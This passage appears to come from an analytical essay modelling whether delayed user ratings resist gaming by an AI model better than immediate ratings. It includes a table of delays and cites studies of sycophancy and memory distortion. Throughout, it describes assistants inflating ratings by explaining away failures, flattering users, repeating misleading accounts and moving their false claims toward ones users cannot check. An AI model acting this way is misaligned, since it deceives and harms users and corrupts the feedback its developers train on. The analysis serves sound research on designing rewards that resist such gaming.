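At p = 0.3, the delayed rating is easier to inflate than the immediate one but still better for training, because waiting increases the reward for real help by a larger factor than the gain from gaming. The ratio of that reward to that gain is higher for the delayed rating once p passes about 0.14, but waiting doesn't reduce the gain from gaming until p passes 0.38. Real help doesn't raise the delayed rating more than gaming does until p passes 0.6. Below that, a developer who keeps only the highest-scoring response would still tend to keep the gamed one.

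These figures apply when users who never learn the outcome keep giving the same credit for real help. If forgetting shrinks the effect of that help on their ratings from 0.3 to 0.1, the ratio at p = 0.1 rises from 3.7 to 7.2.

### When the best delay is a few weeks

Waiting gives outcomes time to appear, but it also gives the assistant time to influence the user. Suppose half of all outcomes become known in the first week, half of the rest in the second, and so on, so that p = 1 − 2^(−T) after T weeks. Suppose also that influence builds up steadily, with a = 0.1T and q = 0.05T. The gain q grows because the assistant gets more chances to explain the failure away and the user's memory of it fades. With g = 1 and the same honest gains as before, the results are:

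| Weeks of waiting | Share who know the outcome | Gaming gain | Honest gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1.00 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.58 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 75% | 0.38 | 0.83 |
| 4 | 94% | 0.28 | 0.96 |
| 8 | 99.6% | 0.41 | 1.00 |

The gain from gaming a rating is lowest after a wait of about four weeks. By then nearly everyone knows the outcome, so waiting longer reveals little more, while the assistant's influence keeps growing. After about twenty weeks, the rating is as easy to game as it was on the first day.

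The theorem by Liang and colleagues has no such turning point. The model here gives the same result if a and q stay at zero, because the gaming gain then halves every week and a longer wait is always better. There is a best delay only if someone can influence the user during the wait or the user's own memory drifts in the assistant's favour. Liang and colleagues assume that neither happens.

The turning point depends more on q than on a. If q grows twice as fast, the best delay falls to just under three weeks and the lowest gaming gain rises to 0.42. If a grows seven times as fast instead, the best delay lengthens to nearly six weeks, because waiting until almost no users are still uninformed becomes more important. A developer worried about influence during the wait might therefore shorten the delay when a longer one would work better.

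Waiting can make a rating easier to game when outcomes are slow to appear. If it took 26 weeks for half of all outcomes to become known, as it might for career advice, the gaming gain would rise to 1.28 after four weeks and 1.53 after eight. With these values for a and q, if half the outcomes take more than about seven weeks to become known, any delay makes the rating easier to game than an immediate one.

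### What the cases say about each quantity

Researchers have measured the immediate gaming gain better than the other quantities, but their estimates vary widely. In the shop study with real people, the misleading assistant scored only 0.05 points higher than the honest one before the outcome. Simulated shoppers, by contrast, gave the misleading assistants mostly fives. A small average can also hide large gains from a few people. When Williams and colleagues made only 2% of users open to manipulation, the assistant learned to treat those users differently. Even if gaming raised their ratings by a whole point, g would be only 0.02.

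Nobody has measured p for an assistant in ordinary use. The shop experimenters set it close to 1 by telling every buyer the result. For calculus teachers it must be near 0, since graduates couldn't know how they would have done with another teacher. Advice has few consequences to notice if nobody follows it, so the share of people who follow it is a rough ceiling on p. In the trial by Luettgau and colleagues, 73.0% of people who discussed their health followed the advice, compared with 64.8% of those who discussed their careers. Some who followed it would still have been unable to tell whether it had helped. Liang and colleagues expect that when consequences unfold in several stages, a simple look at the outcome may not be enough.

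The evidence doesn't settle whether a is positive. The nearest measure comes from Akbulut and colleagues, whose participants rated the assistant's usefulness 0.14 points higher with each daily session. If all of that rise carried over to older advice, a would grow much faster than the 0.1 points a week in the example. But ratings of how appropriate the assistant's responses were stayed flat over the same five days. The sycophantic assistant's helpfulness ratings didn't rise over three weeks, and helpfulness ratings fell in the month-long trial. If users tire of an assistant and also mark down its old advice, a is negative. Waiting then helps even when no outcomes are known, as long as q is below g.

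An assistant trained to raise the late rating would presumably raise it more than those assistants did, since none of them was trying to raise it. The memory experiments suggest how. Loftus's review *Planting misinformation in the human mind* (2005) describes a study by Eakin and colleagues in which a warning given straight after false information helped people resist it, but only if the information didn't come to mind easily. Repetition makes information come to mind more easily, so a company's warning may fail with users who have heard the assistant's version many times. Even a clear explanation helped few students in one of the traffic sign experiments. Loftus and colleagues told students what the study was about, then asked which sign they had seen and which one the questionnaire had mentioned. Of 17 misled students who had chosen the wrong sign, only two got both right.

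The study-skills course suggests that a promise in the first conversation could make a positive with no later contact at all.

In the shop, the misleading assistant scored 1.06 points lower than the honest one after the outcome, which gives q = −1.06. With g = 0.05 and an invented a of 0.5, waiting would help once p passed 0.31. However, the misleading assistant also left its customers worse off, so part of the 1.06-point gap is a fair penalty for bad service. Praise for an unchanged CV does less direct damage and might lose fewer points when the truth comes out.

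The shop also allowed no later contact, and q could grow during such contact. Claude users who had expressed regret gave low ratings even though Claude had usually had a chance to reply, which suggests that q is low when the failure is fresh and obvious. Braun's orange juice experiment points the other way, since an advertisement made people remember the juice as tasting better. Loftus adds that some people who notice a conflict between their memory and a later account conclude that their memory is wrong. Where evidence remains, as with a washing machine that is still too wide for the kitchen, q should stay low for longer. Nobody has measured q for an assistant that keeps talking to the user and has been trained to improve the rating.

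The assumed honest gain of 0.3 for users who never learn the outcome may be too high. The true gain may even be negative where users rate as the students did in the studies by Carrell and West and by Braga and colleagues. If it were −0.2, a delayed rating would penalise real help until p passed 0.17.

### What the model leaves out

The model compares average effects and ignores noise. Revealing an outcome can add noise, because it separates lucky users from unlucky ones. In the shop study, the standard deviation of the misleading assistant's ratings rose from 0.94 to 1.55. That increase alone would require about 2.7 times as many ratings to detect the same effect. At p = 0.8 the larger honest gain would outweigh this, since it cuts the number of ratings needed to detect real help by a factor of eight. At p = 0.1 it cuts that number by only a third, and a little extra noise would cancel the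 reduction.

Missing answers can do more damage. Suppose 80% of users know the outcome but are only a quarter as likely to answer as users who don't, because many informed users have given up on the assistant. Half the answers then come from people who don't know the outcome, and the gaming gain among those who answer is 0.85 instead of 0.46. If informed users were less than about 16% as likely to answer as the others, the delayed rating would be easier to game than the immediate one.

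The model also treats p and a as independent, although later contact could change both. In a trial by Akbulut and colleagues, two of the three groups said they felt less comfortable asking acquaintances, friends and experts for advice after five days of advice from an AI. The trial had no group without an AI, so something else may explain the change. Users sometimes learn from other people that advice was wrong, so an assistant that replaced those conversations would lower p without saying anything false.

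Influence may also build up fastest where outcomes are hardest to recognise. Sharma and colleagues found that, among the riskier Claude conversations, those about distorted beliefs mostly escalated. Users built on what Claude had confirmed and rarely tested it against reality. Conversations about actions mostly stayed at the same level. If influence does build up fastest where outcomes are hardest to recognise, a high a and a low p tend to occur together, and a developer who estimated them from different groups of users would underestimate the gain from gaming.

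Rating scales limit g + a in the other direction, since a user who already gives five out of five can't give more after a month of flattery. The formula also gives only the gain available to an assistant. Whether the assistant learns to get that gain in training depends partly on which messages get credit for the rating.

The most serious omission is that an assistant can influence p by choosing what to be wrong about, so p is not a fixed property of the users. Suppose an assistant exaggerates in two ways when it recommends washing machines. Sometimes it says that a machine will fit the kitchen, which 80% of users can check before they give a rating. Other times it says that the machine will outlast its rivals, which only 10% can check by then. At first, 70% of its exaggerations are about size.

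With immediate ratings, false claims about size and durability both gain 1 point, so there is no reason to prefer either. With delayed ratings and the same values of a and q as in the first example, the average gain is 0.73 points, so the developer concludes that waiting has reduced the gain from gaming by about a quarter. But a false claim about size now gains 0.46 points and one about durability gains 1.37. If training on the delayed rating moves all the exaggeration to durability, gaming will gain 37% more than it did with immediate ratings.

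The dishwasher conversation in the shop experiments looks like a small case of this, since the false claim was about a product the customer would never see. Liang and colleagues also cite theoretical work by Lang and colleagues suggesting that an assistant can learn to deceive users from their feedback when they can't fully observe what it does.

This shift is limited because the user chooses the question. An assistant can't turn a request for a washing machine into a request for a pension, and it has to say something about size if the user asks. In the shop, the lies that survived partial hindsight did customers little harm, but advice about a career or a marriage gives an assistant many more claims to choose from, and most of them take years to check.
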